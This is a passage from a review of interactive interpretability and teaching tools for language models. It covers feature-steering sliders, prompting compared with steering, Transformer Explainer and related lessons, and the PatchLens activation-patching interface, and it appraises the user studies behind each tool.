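Only a minority of the philosophical answers were fully coherent, so part of this change was the model breaking down. Turning down a similar feature in Gemma 2 gave a cleaner result, replacing the disclaimers with fluent text that used "we". The researchers then screened 50 features in Qwen for other coherent switches and found none, but the text had already deteriorated at the strengths where the style changed. It is therefore still unknown how common such switches are.

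Testing one slider at a time can mislead people in another way. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen picked three Qwen features, with labels about philosophy of mind, AI disclaimers and wonder. Turning down any one of them left a tomato soup recipe intact. Turning down all three together preserved the recipe's grammar but replaced its contents with placeholder text. A careful user who tested each slider separately would wrongly conclude that none of them matters for recipes.

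The greater length of the combined push might explain the damage. The three directions added up to a vector of length 1.91, so a strength of 500 on each gave a total push of 955. To test whether length alone was responsible, the researchers pushed the model in random directions at a strength of 1,000. Placeholder text appeared in 6 of 2,400 answers, compared with 7 of 72 when they turned down the three features. But the random pushes did make the model's vocabulary less varied.

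They also found that automatic checks can miss broken text. The usual checks, which look for loops and odd lengths, detected no failures at some settings where the variety of words had dropped to a third of normal. An interface that relied on these checks to mark a slider's safe range would make that range too wide.

### Students who already knew what a feature was

*ConceptViz* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025) combines searching, inspecting and steering on one screen. It works with Gemma-2-2B, using an autoencoder that turns the 2,304 activations at each of 26 layers into 16,384 features. When the user types a concept, the tool recommends a layer and displays its features on a map. The user can then read the texts that activate a feature, enter new text to see which words activate it, and steer the model at several strengths side by side. Steering adds the feature's direction to the activations,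 so ConceptViz is a collaborative interface.

ConceptViz makes its map by running UMAP on embeddings of the features' labels, so features with similar descriptions appear near each other. Their directions in the model may still be very different, and a feature with a wrong label will appear in the wrong neighborhood.

A second display helps users catch bad labels. It ranks sample texts by how strongly they activate the feature and by how closely they resemble its label, and shows where the two rankings disagree. In one example, an expert examined a feature labeled as about plants and found that a text about a factory activated it strongly, so the feature apparently responded to the word "plant" as well as the topic. The expert then steered the model as it continued a sentence about a beautiful garden. Turning the feature up led to more vegetation in the continuation, and turning it down led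 to less.

That steering test couldn't separate the two explanations, because in a garden, both the word and the topic lead to plants. A sentence about a car company would have been more informative. The tool's input tests worked better in a second example, where the user compared two features related to superheroes. One responded to Harry Potter but not to Hercules or the Monkey King Sun Wukong, so the user concluded that it was specific to entertainment franchises, a guess that more examples could confirm or refute.

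The user study had 12 participants, all computer science students who had taken part in language model research and knew something about sparse autoencoders. After 20 minutes of training, they looked for the feature most relevant to "negative emotions" and then explored a topic of their own. Li and colleagues interviewed the participants and collected ratings, whose averages ranged from 4.33 to 4.67 out of 5. Every participant was willing to use the tool again.

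These ratings show that the students liked the tool and found it useful. The researchers could have obtained stronger evidence from the first task by steering with each student's chosen feature and checking whether the output became more negative. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their findings may not capture the difficulties novices would face. One participant said that finding something meaningful by steering could take several attempts, which fits the Eiffel Tower session.

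### Steering for everyone else

*Designing Intuitive Interfaces for Feature Steering of LLMs*, presented at the IASDR design research conference in 2025, addresses the complaint that existing interfaces overwhelm laypeople with options. Its designers developed a simpler interface through two phases of user research, then tested how it represented features, how it helped people get started and whether it built an intuition for steering. The interface changes the activations of Llama 3.1 8B through Ember, a service from the interpretability company Goodfire, and lets users compare answers. The tests suggested that the most valuable use for laypeople was creating personas for particular purposes.

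That finding is about what people want to do with steering. It also shifts the focus from individual features to personas, which mix many traits, and someone can be happy with a persona without knowing what any one slider contributed. *Steerable Chatbots* also studies how to make a chatbot suit its user. In it, 14 people personalized their conversations through three interfaces that steer activations toward their preferences. The results support steering as a way to match a chatbot's answers to what people like, but that is different from helping them understand the chatbot.

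The most detailed user study is of *DimSteer* (Mallavarapu and Gu, 2026), a writing tool whose sliders act on activations but don't use a sparse autoencoder. For each writing task, the system generates 30 drafts with Qwen3.5-4B, averages the activations at layer 21 over each draft, and turns up to three of the top directions from a principal component analysis into sliders. A second language model reads drafts from the two ends of each direction and names the slider, for example "Formality". The labeling therefore draws on both ends of the scale instead of only the top examples, but the model wrote those drafts without steering. Short previews show what each end looks like, and the user can highlight the changes from the original draft.

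All 16 participants had experience with prompting, and 13 used AI tools for writing every day. Each participant revised the same five drafts twice, once by typing instructions and once with the sliders, and half of the participants started with the sliders. The same model produced the text in both conditions. The ratings in the table are medians on a seven-point scale.

| Measure | Prompts | Sliders |
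|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 5 | 2 |
| Effort | 6 | 2 |
| Frustration | 5 | 2 |
| Average time per task | 5.7 minutes | 3.2 minutes |
| Success, as judged by the participant | 6 | 6 |
| Felt more in control with this interface | 7 people | 9 people |
| Would rather use it for their own writing | 8 people | 8 people |

The sliders clearly made revising easier. This may be partly because participants in the slider condition had fewer options. They were told to rely on the sliders, while participants typing prompts could ask for anything and had to decide what. Nobody outside the study judged the finished texts, so it's unclear whether the faster revisions were as good.

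Participants mostly found the labels accurate, with a median rating of 5. They were less sure that a slider changed only what its label described, with a median of 4.5, which was not reliably above the neutral midpoint. The sliders were therefore probably entangled to some degree, like those for glasses and age. Thirteen of the 16 participants used the highlighting to see what had changed. Mallavarapu and Gu tell designers to treat each slider as a hypothesis about what it controls, and many of their participants seem to have done so.

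The paper's most interesting claim is that sliders show people options they wouldn't have thought of. All participants agreed that the sliders covered things they wanted to adjust, yet all but one indicated that they wouldn't have thought to type a request for those changes. This is doubtful for sliders named "Formality" and "Directness", because one participant had already asked for a message that was "more straight to the point" and then recognized "Directness" as the control for it. A slider called "Dissonance" is a better example, because a participant who wanted a storm to feel more uncomfortable said they couldn't have described it that way. All participants had written down their intentions before they saw the sliders, so systematically comparing those notes with the labels would test the claim better than asking people afterward what they would have thought of.

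Participants also said that the text generally changed as they expected when they moved a slider. That rating comes closest to measuring understanding, but people gave it after seeing the results, and the previews had shown them roughly what to expect. To test their intuitions, researchers could hide the previews, show participants a new draft and ask them to predict which of several versions a slider will produce.

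### Would a prompt do the same job?

One objection to all of these tools is that a person who wants the Eiffel Tower in every answer can just ask for it. On 400 test questions, answers generated with a system prompt instruction to mention the tower scored 1.67 out of 2 on the AxBench scale, while answers steered with feature 21576 at its best single strength scored 0.44. The prompted answers scored higher on all three ratings, including fluency.

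Prompting also did better in other direct comparisons. AxBench found that it beat steering with autoencoder features by a wide margin, and the better-chosen features of Jørgensen and Hansen narrowed the gap without closing it. They add that the comparison can seem unfair, because developers train chatbots to follow instructions but not to respond well to steering. That is a reasonable defense of autoencoders as a research method, but it doesn't help a user who only wants the better result. *Mind the Coherence Gap* compared prompts with Auto Steer, a Goodfire tool that picks the features for the user, across several kinds of behavior. Auto Steer tended to make the text less coherent, and the post calls prompting the cheapest and most reliable control. The post describes a week-long project from January 2025, so its evidence is modest, but it tested the kind of ready-made tool that a non-specialist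 might use.

The best-known reply comes from Goodfire's *Feature Steering for Reliable and Expressive AI Engineering* (2024), which presents steering as an addition to prompting. The company argues that a user can ask for concise answers in a prompt but can set how concise they are with a slider, and it illustrates this with a chart of average response lengths at different steering strengths. A business with ten groups of customers could also keep one prompt and ten slider settings instead of ten prompts. Goodfire, which was selling this technology, overstates the contrast when it claims that prompting alone can't achieve graded requests such as fewer trumpets in a song. People can write "a little more formal" or "in about 50 words" in a prompt. Some evidence suggests that prompts handle one graded attribute fairly well but are much less dependable with two at once, so the case for sliders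 should be strongest when a user wants to balance several qualities. That case is weaker if the sliders interfere with one another, as the three Qwen features did.

A saved slider setting is repeatable in that it adds exactly the same vector every time, whereas rewording a prompt may change the answer in unintended ways. But the vector's effect varies between questions. A setting of 8 made the model respond as if it were a metal tower in one conversation and did nothing noticeable in the next. Individual answers can jump like this even when the average changes smoothly, as it does in Goodfire's chart. DimSteer's sliders carry over even less between tasks, because the system works out new directions for each one. "Formality" appeared for both a team announcement and an urgent request for help, but the two sliders used separate directions that happened to get the same name.

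Some of DimSteer's participants wanted to type instructions for big changes and move sliders for small ones, which the full version of the tool allows. Goodfire has since deprecated the autoencoder demo and programming interface it was promoting, according to a February 2026 notice. The company had also used autoencoders outside text. *Painting with Concepts* (Deng, Balsam and colleagues, 2025) describes its public tool for painting with an image model's features, a successor in spirit to GANPaint.

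Writers who only want a different draft lose little by going back to prompts. But prompting can't show whether feature 21576 affects how the model talks about business, because a prompt changes many features at once. To find out, a person needs to change that feature alone, at several strengths and on several questions, and compare the results with those of a random change of the same size. None of the tested interfaces guides people through that comparison.

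## Interactive lessons compared with static ones

Lessons about neural networks guide people through experiments, though usually simple ones. To test fairly directly whether interaction helps, researchers can give some people an interactive lesson and others an article or video on the same subject, then ask everyone the same questions.

*Transformer Explainer* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes and tests a web page that teaches beginners about the transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots. The page runs GPT-2, an early and fairly small language model, in the browser, so users can experiment without installing anything. More than 490,000 people have used it.

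### What a learner can change

The user types some text, and the page splits it into tokens. "Data visualization empowers" becomes four tokens, because GPT-2 splits "empowers" into "em" and "powers". Each token becomes a vector, and ribbons trace the vectors from left to right through the model. Clicking a component opens an animation of its arithmetic.

One of these animations covers attention, which lets each token draw on the ones before it. The model uses each token's vector to compute three others, called the query, the key and the value. Suppose the current token's query is (1, 2), its own key is (0, 2) and the previous token's key is (2, 0). Multiplying the query's coordinates by the matching coordinates of each key and adding the products gives a score of 4 for the current token and 2 for the previous one. The model divides these scores by √2, because the vectors have two coordinates,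 and turns the results into shares of 80 and 20 percent. It then mixes the two tokens' values in those proportions. The user can hover over a cell to see its number, and can switch between the many attention heads that carry out this calculation in parallel.

The last step is to pick the next token. The model gives every possible token a score, z, and the page shows how the scores become probabilities:

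probability = exp(z ÷ T) ÷ (the sum of the same expression over all tokens)

The user sets the temperature, T, with a slider. If the only three possible tokens have scores of 2, 1 and 0, a temperature of 1 gives them probabilities of 67, 24 and 9 percent. At 0.5 the first token's probability rises to 87 percent, and at 2 it falls to 51 percent. Two other settings remove unlikely tokens. Top-k keeps the k most likely tokens, and top-p keeps the smallest group whose probabilities add up to more than p. With a temperature of 1 and p at 0.7, the first two tokens stay, because the first token's 67 percent is below 70 percent.

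Users of Transformer Explainer can change the input and how GPT-2 picks its next token. They can't change the model's activations, so the interface is exploratory. PatchLens, which researchers have compared with Transformer Explainer, does let users change activations.

People often describe temperature as a "creativity" control. Cho and colleagues hoped that seeing how the slider changes the probabilities would give people a more accurate idea, but one participant in their study praised the sliders for showing "how much creativity I want it to have". The participant may have been using shorthand, or may still have thought of temperature as creativity after the lesson.

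### Ninety beginners and seven questions

Cho and colleagues recruited 90 people who wanted to know how text-generating AI works but said they didn't understand it. Thirty percent had a background in computer science or information technology. The researchers randomly assigned 30 people each to the web page, a popular blog post about GPT-2 or a video series by the YouTube channel 3Blue1Brown. They cut material unrelated to six learning objectives from the blog post and videos, so that a learner could finish any of the three lessons in about half an hour. Participants studied for up to 45 minutes and then took a closed-book quiz with seven multiple-choice questions.

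Users of the web page got 73.3 percent of the answers right on average, or about five out of seven. They scored significantly higher than both the blog group and the video group (p = 0.021 for each). The tests were one-sided, so they could detect only an advantage for the web page. Two-sided tests would roughly double the p-values to 0.042, still below the usual threshold of 0.05.

The results for the separate learning objectives are less secure.

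| Subject of the question | Web page against blog | Web page against video |
|---|---|---|
| Generating text one token at a time | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Overall structure of the model | No significant difference | Better (p = 0.026) |
| Turning text into vectors | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Attention | Nearly significant (p = 0.056) | Nearly significant (p = 0.056) |
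| The layers that process each token after attention | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Probabilities and settings such as temperature | Better (p = 0.011) | No significant difference |

If these p-values are doubled too, only the one for the advantage over the blog on probabilities remains below 0.05. The p-values also don't measure how large the gains were, only how unlikely gains at least that large would be by chance alone.

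Cho and colleagues point out that the advantages appeared where the page gives people the most to do. The layers after attention had no interactive elements, and scores on that question were lower. Two exceptions weaken this as evidence for interaction. Users could also click a button to generate one token after another, and open a detailed view of how text becomes vectors, but neither subject shows a significant advantage. Perhaps those questions were easy enough for everyone.

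A bigger difficulty is that the study compares three whole lessons. The web page differs from the other two in its text, drawings and pacing as well as its controls, so we can't credit the controls alone with the better scores. A version of the page with the sliders and text box locked would have isolated their effect. The quiz may also have slightly favored the web page, since two of the three instructors who helped choose the objectives and review the questions were among the tool's authors. The researchers excluded 38 of the 128 participants, for reasons such as rushing the quiz or barely using the material. This was a sensible way to remove inattentive answers, but it means the results describe motivated learners.

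### The feeling of having understood

The video group did worse on the quiz than the web page's users but rated their own understanding about as highly. Cho and colleagues suggest that the videos produced an "illusory understanding", in which a smooth, coherent story makes people think they have understood something they can't recall. One viewer rated their understanding 4 out of 5 but admitted that they didn't really remember the details during the quiz.

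The idea goes back to the illusion of explanatory depth, which the psychologists Rozenblit and Keil described in 2002. They had people rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zippers, write an explanation of how one works, and then rate their understanding again. The second ratings were lower because people noticed gaps in their understanding when they tried to explain the device. People can easily mistake familiarity with a device, or with what it does, for knowledge of how its parts make it work.

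Explanations of AI systems can also lead people to overestimate how well they understand those systems. In an experiment by Chromik and others, people became less confident in their understanding after a test. An interactive display could easily encourage the same overconfidence, since a slider that responds smoothly makes a model feel familiar.

The evidence that the videos caused such an illusion is suggestive at best. It comes from group averages, and finding no significant difference between two groups' ratings doesn't show that the ratings were equal. Some viewers also complained of trouble remembering the material rather than understanding it. One found the video "not confusing, but hard to retain". Someone who understood an explanation and then forgot it might only need a short quiz halfway through, which several viewers asked for.

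Cho and colleagues also suggest that a live model may improve calibration, because a learner who expects the wrong result finds out immediately. This is plausible, but it depends on the learner having a specific expectation before moving the slider. The web page's users were more confident than the video group that they could explain the basics of a transformer (p = 0.047). One thought they could map out the process as "the equivalent of a children's drawing of the solar system in crayon". This user sounds well calibrated, but nobody tested whether they could map it out.

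### Liking a lesson and learning from it

Showing that people enjoy interactive lessons is much easier than showing that they learn more from them. Before the main study, Cho and colleagues had 145 people try a blog post and an earlier version of the web page, and 74 percent preferred the web page. This usability test measured what people thought of the two lessons.

Lee, Hoover and colleagues (2023) found a similar preference for *Diffusion Explainer*, their page about Stable Diffusion, a model that makes pictures from text. A user picks one of 13 prompts and watches noise turn into a picture, step by step. She can also compare two prompts that differ by a few words, and change the guidance scale, which controls how closely the picture follows the prompt. Unlike the transformer page, which runs GPT-2 live, this page shows results that the researchers computed beforehand, so the user can't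 try her own prompt.

Fifty-six people with little knowledge of AI used both this page and a blog post, half of them starting with each, and 44 preferred the page. They rated the page 4.29 out of 5 for explaining the guidance scale and 4.16 for explaining how changes to a prompt affect the picture, compared with 2.91 and 2.86 for the blog post. The study provides strong evidence that people preferred the page but no evidence that they learned more from it, because the quiz only checked that they had used the material, with easy questions such as which guidance values the page offers.

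The page uses UMAP to draw the path that each picture takes from noise to finished image, and participants rated these paths 3.96 out of 5. But distances on a UMAP map are unreliable, so a beginner could find the map helpful and still wrongly conclude that two pictures are very different because their paths end far apart.

GAN Lab, a web page from 2018, gives users more control than either of these. It trains a GAN that produces dots on a square instead of pictures, so everything the two networks do is easy to draw. Users can train one network at a time. Training only the discriminator changes the colored background, which shows its classifications, while the generated dots stay where they are. Training only the generator moves the dots toward areas that the discriminator currently classifies as real, which may be the wrong places if the discriminator is out of date. This is a clever way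 to show why the two networks have to take turns. Like TensorFlow Playground, GAN Lab is a collaborative interface. Its designers use an imagined data scientist named Alice to illustrate what a beginner might discover, but her success isn't evidence of how often real beginners make the same discoveries.

### The same lesson with and without the simulations

Zhao, Michal and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking Like a Scientist*, came closer to isolating the effect of interaction. They made PDF versions of four of Google's "AI Explorables", which are articles with built-in simulations. The PDFs had the same explanations but nothing to adjust. The articles covered the worldviews built into datasets, measures of diversity, fairness and language models. Each of the 605 participants had one topic and got the interactive version, the PDF or no tutorial.

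Before and after the lesson, participants answered questions about realistic cases, such as a company that screens job applicants with a system trained on old résumés. They had to identify the main problem and choose suitable remedies. People who used the interactive versions improved significantly on three of the four topics. The table shows some of the average before and after scores, out of 1.

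| Topic and task | Interactive version | PDF |
|---|---|---|
| Diversity, choosing remedies | 0.65 to 0.86 | 0.62 to 0.74 |
| Fairness, choosing remedies | 0.61 to 0.78 | 0.61 to 0.65 |
| Datasets, identifying the problem | 0.46 to 0.65 | 0.37 to 0.70 |

The interactive version has the larger gain in the first two rows and the PDF in the third. When Zhao and colleagues combined all the topics and adjusted for pre-test scores, the PDF group scored 0.01 lower than the interactive group, which was not a significant difference. The margin of error is about 0.06 either way, so the simulations are unlikely to have an average advantage of more than about 0.07, at least on this test.

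The group with no tutorial finished only 0.04 below the interactive group, a difference that was again not significant. On the dataset topic, its score rose from 0.46 to 0.58, a gain of 0.12, compared with 0.14 for the interactive group. Practice may explain the gain without a tutorial, or the second set of questions may have been easier. Zhao and colleagues conclude that interactive simulations effectively improve AI literacy, but most of the improvement on this topic would apparently have happened without them.

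The study's best evidence for the simulations comes from questions on topics that people hadn't been assigned. When scores were adjusted for performance on the assigned topic, people with no tutorial scored 0.14 lower on these questions than the interactive group, a significant difference. The PDF group scored 0.06 lower than the interactive group, which was not significant. A lesson therefore seems to have helped people with unfamiliar cases, but the study doesn't show that it had to be interactive.

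### Why did scores on language models fall?

On the fourth topic, language models, all three groups did worse on some measures after the lesson than before. Zhao and colleagues suggest that language models are harder to learn about because they work with probabilities and are less intuitive, while fairness and diversity rest on more concrete ethical ideas. They recommend giving learners more support, such as worked examples.

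A confusing lesson may explain part of the decline, but not all of it, because the group that had no tutorial also declined. Harder questions in the second test would explain the decline in all three groups, just as easier ones would explain why people with no tutorial improved on the questions about datasets. With so few questions on each topic, one difficult question could change the average a lot.

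People's confidence, however, went in the opposite direction. Self-rated AI literacy rose from 3.56 to 3.77 out of 5 in the interactive group and by 0.15 in the PDF group. The small rise among people with no tutorial was not significant. This looks like another illusion of understanding, in both the interactive and static groups. The comparison isn't exact, though, because many of the self-rating questions were about people's ability to use AI in everyday life. A lesson could reasonably make someone more confident about that without helping them spot a problem in a particular case.

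### Does more interaction mean more learning?

Zhao and colleagues found that the number of times people interacted with a lesson was mostly a poor predictor of how much they improved. If manipulating a simulation were what taught people, those who did more of it should usually have learned more. In the fairness lesson, however, people who interacted more with the part about identifying problems also improved more (a correlation of 0.36), though this may be because more motivated people both click more and learn more.

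*Explorable Proofs* (2026), a study about mathematics rather than AI, found that participants answered questions about proofs more correctly and in more detail when they could step through the proofs with examples. They opened an average of 10.8 examples, compared with 2.8 queries in the version without this feature. The researchers think quick switching between examples may have caused the improvement, but they note that the interface's novelty may also have kept people more engaged. These results don't contradict Zhao's study, which compared people using the same lesson. A lesson that makes experimenting quick may help everyone a little, even if the most active users gain no more than the rest.

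Researchers are also starting to evaluate lessons automatically by counting what each lesson lets people do. *Evaluating Interactivity* (Wang, Wang and Wen, 2026) scored 2,497 AI-generated explorable explanations by mapping the states that a user can reach and comparing the map with an ideal one. The scores correlated fairly well with ratings of teaching quality in one sample (0.58), but barely in a second, less balanced sample (0.125). The ratings came from six people with training in computer science, who already knew the kind of material the explanations were meant to teach, and the study did not test learners.

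### Interactive explanations of single predictions

Lessons like these explain how a type of model works in general. Other researchers have studied whether interaction helps people with individual predictions, and their results are no more encouraging. In 2021, Liu, Lai and Tan ran large randomized experiments on three prediction tasks. Interactive explanations made the AI's assistance seem more useful, but they improved people's decisions very little and may have reinforced existing biases.

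A 2024 experiment by Nguyen and others used an image classifier that identified birds by matching parts of a photograph to parts of known examples. Users could change which parts it relied on and see how its answer changed. Eighteen expert users made about 1,400 decisions, and their accuracy was not significantly better than with static explanations. In 2025, Panigrahi and others studied 24 people who used interactive versions of three common kinds of explanation, also for identifying birds. The controls helped people find relevant information quickly and explore further, but also created new difficulties.

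The first two studies measured the quality of decisions, so participants may have learned something about the model that didn't help them with the task. Users who see a classifier change its answer can learn that the answer depends on which part of the image it uses, but not which answer is right. Someone who isn't sure what bird she is looking at may stop when the classifier's answer matches her guess.

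### How much guidance do learners need?

The first version of Transformer Explainer that Cho and colleagues tested left people to explore by themselves, and some didn't know what to look at first. The researchers then added a card in the corner of the screen that guides users through 20 short pages. Each page explains one idea, highlights the relevant part of the display and, where possible, includes instructions on what to click or adjust. In the main study, complaints about not knowing where to start almost disappeared, and participants rated the card the most helpful feature.

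Users also rated the chance to enter their own text among the three best features, and 26 of the 30 named interactivity as one of the things that helped them most. Everyone in the group had both the card and the freedom to ignore it, so the quiz results don't show which helped more.

There is still a good argument for guidance. A beginner who explores freely has to decide which experiment to run and how to interpret it, and a single trial can easily mislead her, as the sliders in the previous section show. A guide can have her change one setting at a time and try it on several inputs. But if the guide explains everything in advance, she may follow along without noticing what she doesn't understand, as with the videos.

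Asking for a prediction before each experiment would reduce that danger. For example, the card could show a list of possible next tokens and ask whether any temperature would put the second ahead of the first. A learner who thinks of temperature as creativity may well say yes. She could then move the slider through its full range and see that the order never changes, because the model divides every score by the same number.

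## PatchLens: non-experts moving internal states between prompts

Users of Transformer Explainer can watch what happens between the input and the output, but they can't change it. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) presents a web page that lets beginners make such changes. A user runs two prompts, drags the model's internal state from one point in the first run into the second, and sees whether the answer changes. This replaces activations while the model is running, so PatchLens is a collaborative interface. Researchers already used both of its techniques, but normally by writing code. The model runs on a remote research service, so users can work with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which is hundreds of times larger than Transformer Explainer's GPT-2.

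### Reading a half-finished answer

A transformer keeps a running vector, or state, for each token in the prompt. Each layer calculates an update and adds it:

new state = old state + update

The update can use the states of earlier tokens but not later ones. Researchers call the series of states at one token its residual stream. After the last layer, the model scores each possible next token by comparing the state at the final token with a vector for each token in its vocabulary.

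The logit lens applies that last step early, to the states in the middle of the model. The blogger nostalgebraist, who introduced it in 2020 in *interpreting GPT*, found that GPT-2's middle layers often gave sensible guesses that later layers refined. For example, after "GPT-3, an aut", an early guess was "autoreceptor", and the model later settled on "autoregressive".

Suppose the vocabulary has only two words, with the vectors (1, 0) for "Rome" and (0, 1) for "Paris". If the state at a middle layer is (1, 1.5), the lens gives Rome a score of 1 and Paris a score of 1.5, or probabilities of 38 and 62 percent. The remaining layers then add (2, −0.5). The final state is (3, 1), which gives Rome 88 percent and Paris 12 percent. The lens showed "Paris" because its calculation leaves out what the later layers add. A real model also rescales the state before computing the scores.

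The lens can also give a misleading picture of a state, because early layers may represent information in a different format from the last one. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) found in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* that for two models, the lens's top prediction in more than half of the layers was often the input token. Their tuned lens adds a trained translation step for each layer and predicts the model's final output much better. PatchLens uses the plain version because a tuned lens needs separate training for every model and adds a step that the model doesn't perform. This is reasonable for a teaching tool, but a beginner who sees nonsense in the first few layers can't tell whether it comes from the model or the lens.

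### Dragging the Eiffel Tower into the Colosseum

PatchLens shows each prompt as a grid with a row for every token and a column for every layer. Each cell contains the lens's top prediction, shaded by probability. Clicking a cell opens a list of the ten highest-ranked tokens.

In Lincroft and colleagues' main example, the source prompt is "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and the target prompt is "The Colosseum is in the city of". Without any changes, the model completes the target prompt with "Rome". The user clicks the source cell for "Tower" at layer 20, where the lens ranks "France" first and "Paris" third. She then drags it to the same layer of the target grid and drops it on "um", the last of the four tokens in "Colosseum". PatchLens runs the target prompt again, replaces the state at "um" with the one from "Tower", and computes the later layers from the changed state. A third grid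 shows the result, with the affected cells in color and "Paris" as the new answer.

Researchers call this activation patching. The last token of a name is a natural place to try it, because earlier tokens' states can't contain the whole name. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) found that restoring the state there typically strongly affected whether a model recalled a fact, though for Madame de Montesson the decisive word was "Madame".

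Patching avoids one of the main difficulties with feature sliders because users don't have to choose a strength. The model computed the inserted state itself, although that state would not normally occur when it processes a sentence about the Colosseum. A well-chosen pair of prompts also rules out some explanations. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that both prompts are in English and ask for the location of a landmark, so the patch tests only what differs between them.

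### What one patch proves

The patch shows that replacing this one state was enough to change "Rome" to "Paris" in this pair of prompts, but not what in the state was responsible. Lincroft and colleagues overstate the result when they write that the user establishes that the tokens she read in the cell were information the output depended on. The vector she moved contains thousands of numbers, and she read only a few words from it. The later layers may have derived the city from a representation of the Eiffel Tower itself. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that the logit lens, like a probe, shows at most what information can be recovered from a state.

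Some patches change the answer without teaching the user anything about how the model reached it. If she drags the source's last cell in the last layer onto the same place in the target, the answer has to become "Paris", because the model calculates its answer directly from that state.

The result can also depend on the layer. *MicroLens* (2026) describes a model answering a question about the capital of the state that contains Dallas. "Texas" is readable from the model's internal states at both the city's name and the last token. Replacing the internal state at the city's name with the one from the same question about Oakland changes the answer up to layer 24 but has no effect from layer 25 on. Doing the same at the last token has no effect up to layer 24 but changes the answer from layer 25 on. A user who tried only layer 20 would conclude that the last token doesn't matter, and a user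 who tried only layer 30 would conclude the same about the city's name.

A state may matter even when patching it has no effect. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of a component that needs two correct inputs. Restoring either input alone changes nothing, although the model uses both. If either input is sufficient, removing one also changes nothing, because the other takes over. Researchers have found such backup components in real models. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026), Joshi, Mueller and colleagues add that a successful patch doesn't show that the patched component is the only one that could have produced the change.

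Judging a patch by the model's top word can hide a large effect. Suppose Rome scores 5 and Paris 2, and a patch changes the scores to 3.6 and 3.4. The gap has fallen from 3 to 0.2, but the answer is still "Rome". A second patch that moves each score by only 0.2 could then change the answer and seem more important than the first. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore prefer to measure the gap between the scores. In PatchLens, a user who clicks the final cell can at least check whether "Paris" has moved up the list.

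Researchers deal with these problems by patching many layers and positions in many pairs of prompts. They still need care, because a component's measured effect partly depends on the state of other components and so can change with the prompt (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026, *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*). Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims that specialists made in 50 papers about the insides of models, and judged that roughly half could be read as going beyond the evidence.

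### Thirteen philosophy students and a code notebook

Before designing PatchLens, Lincroft and colleagues ran a workshop for 13 philosophy graduate students with no background in machine learning research. The students worked through a tutorial on the logit lens in a code notebook, using Llama-3.1-8B, and then explored a question of their own.

Nine of the ten who finished found something potentially interesting. One student wrote a prompt to test whether gender stereotypes appear in the middle layers. It paired "man" with "woman", "king" with "queen" and "actor" with "actress", then ended with "pilot". "Steward" ranked highly in several layers before the top result in the last layer became "co", presumably the start of "copilot". Another student tested a rhyming poem and saw fragments that nearly rhymed before the final word appeared.

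The student with the pilot prompt wasn't sure how to draw firm conclusions from it about the model's general behavior. "Steward" might reflect a stereotype about women in aviation, or it might just be another job on a plane. To find out, the student would have needed to reverse the pairs, try other occupations and count the results, which was hard to do in the notebook without programming. The lens also works best when the next word is a single predictable token, so students had to revise their prompts. One student generated more variations than they could read. Several students asked for a way to test whether the model uses what the lens shows, which is why PatchLens includes patching.

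Most students said their understanding of how language models produce text had grown, but some became less confident that they could explain it. One student with a computer science background wrote, "I think I understand a lot less about how LLMs work". The students whose confidence fell had been the most confident at the start. Lincroft and colleagues interpret this as recalibration, since these students were also making competent observations. That fits the illusion of explanatory depth. But people who start near the top of a scale have more room to move down than up. The workshop also didn't test the students' knowledge, so we can't tell whether their lower ratings were more accurate.

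The students were also confused because they had expected a model to make one prediction at the end of a prompt, but the lens showed them one at every token. The unplanned discussion of this took up much of the session, and one student called it "really, really helpful".

### How the workshop shaped the design

Ten of the 13 students were at most slightly familiar with heatmaps, and they struggled to connect the usual chart to the residual stream. PatchLens therefore puts words in the cells, draws arrows to show how states pass from layer to layer, and uses the same grid for reading and patching. When the user selects a cell, the interface highlights the earlier tokens and layers that could have influenced it.

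To help users design experiments, PatchLens offers guided activities made up of short units. Each unit explains a concept, supplies prompts that the activity's author has already checked, and invites the learner to try her own. A beginner's first experiment should therefore produce a readable result, and she doesn't have to wonder whether a badly written prompt caused a strange one. Hints appear only on request. The first hints indicate what to look at, later ones point to particular rows or controls, and the last loads a working experiment. The activities still don't have users repeat an experiment on enough cases to see a pattern, which the "steward" finding required.

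Lincroft and colleagues also wanted to state each technique's limits beside its results, because they expected users to miss a warning placed elsewhere. They acknowledge that the current version only partly does this. A patch's output doesn't show that the patch tested only one position and layer, or that the words came from an approximate lens.

A pilot with ten more philosophy students found further problems. The nine who completed a standard usability questionnaire gave PatchLens an average of 51.9 out of 100, where 68 is the usual benchmark. Two students lost confidence in the tool after a space at the end of a prompt produced misleading output. The researchers fixed that bug and added a walkthrough. They decided against letting users patch several places at once, to keep the idea simple. As a result, users can't discover cases where two states matter only together.

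### Sixty-one beginners compare two tools

For the main study, Lincroft and colleagues recruited people online who were interested in how AI works but had no formal background in it. They randomly assigned participants to use either PatchLens with a guided tutorial or Transformer Explainer. After exclusions, 32 people remained in the PatchLens group and 29 in the Transformer Explainer group. Transformer Explainer was a demanding comparison because Cho and colleagues had already found that its users scored higher than people who read a blog post or watched videos.

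After using the tool, participants answered 13 multiple-choice questions about language models and then rated how well they could explain nine related subjects.

| Measure | PatchLens | Transformer Explainer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers out of 13 | 7.44 | 8.66 |
| Self-rated understanding, from 1 to 5 | 3.45 | 3.30 |
| Wrote at least one prompt from scratch | 21 of 32 | 1 of 29 |
| Different prompts run by the whole group | 211 | 27 |
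| Median mental demand, from 0 to 10 | 7 | 8 |

The PatchLens group answered 1.22 fewer questions correctly than the Transformer Explainer group, with a 95 percent interval from 2.78 fewer to 0.34 more. The study could reliably detect only a difference of about 2.2 questions or more, so it doesn't establish that Transformer Explainer taught more. Still, Transformer Explainer could have a large advantage on this test, while any advantage for PatchLens is unlikely to be more than a third of a question.

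The two groups rated their understanding about equally, although the PatchLens group scored lower. When the researchers converted the ratings to percentages, PatchLens users' ratings exceeded their scores on six of the nine subjects, compared with one for Transformer Explainer. This could indicate overconfidence, but a rating of 3 out of 5 doesn't necessarily mean someone expects to get half of the questions right. The comparison between the groups is more informative than the exact gaps, and it gives no sign that moving states made people better judges of what they knew.

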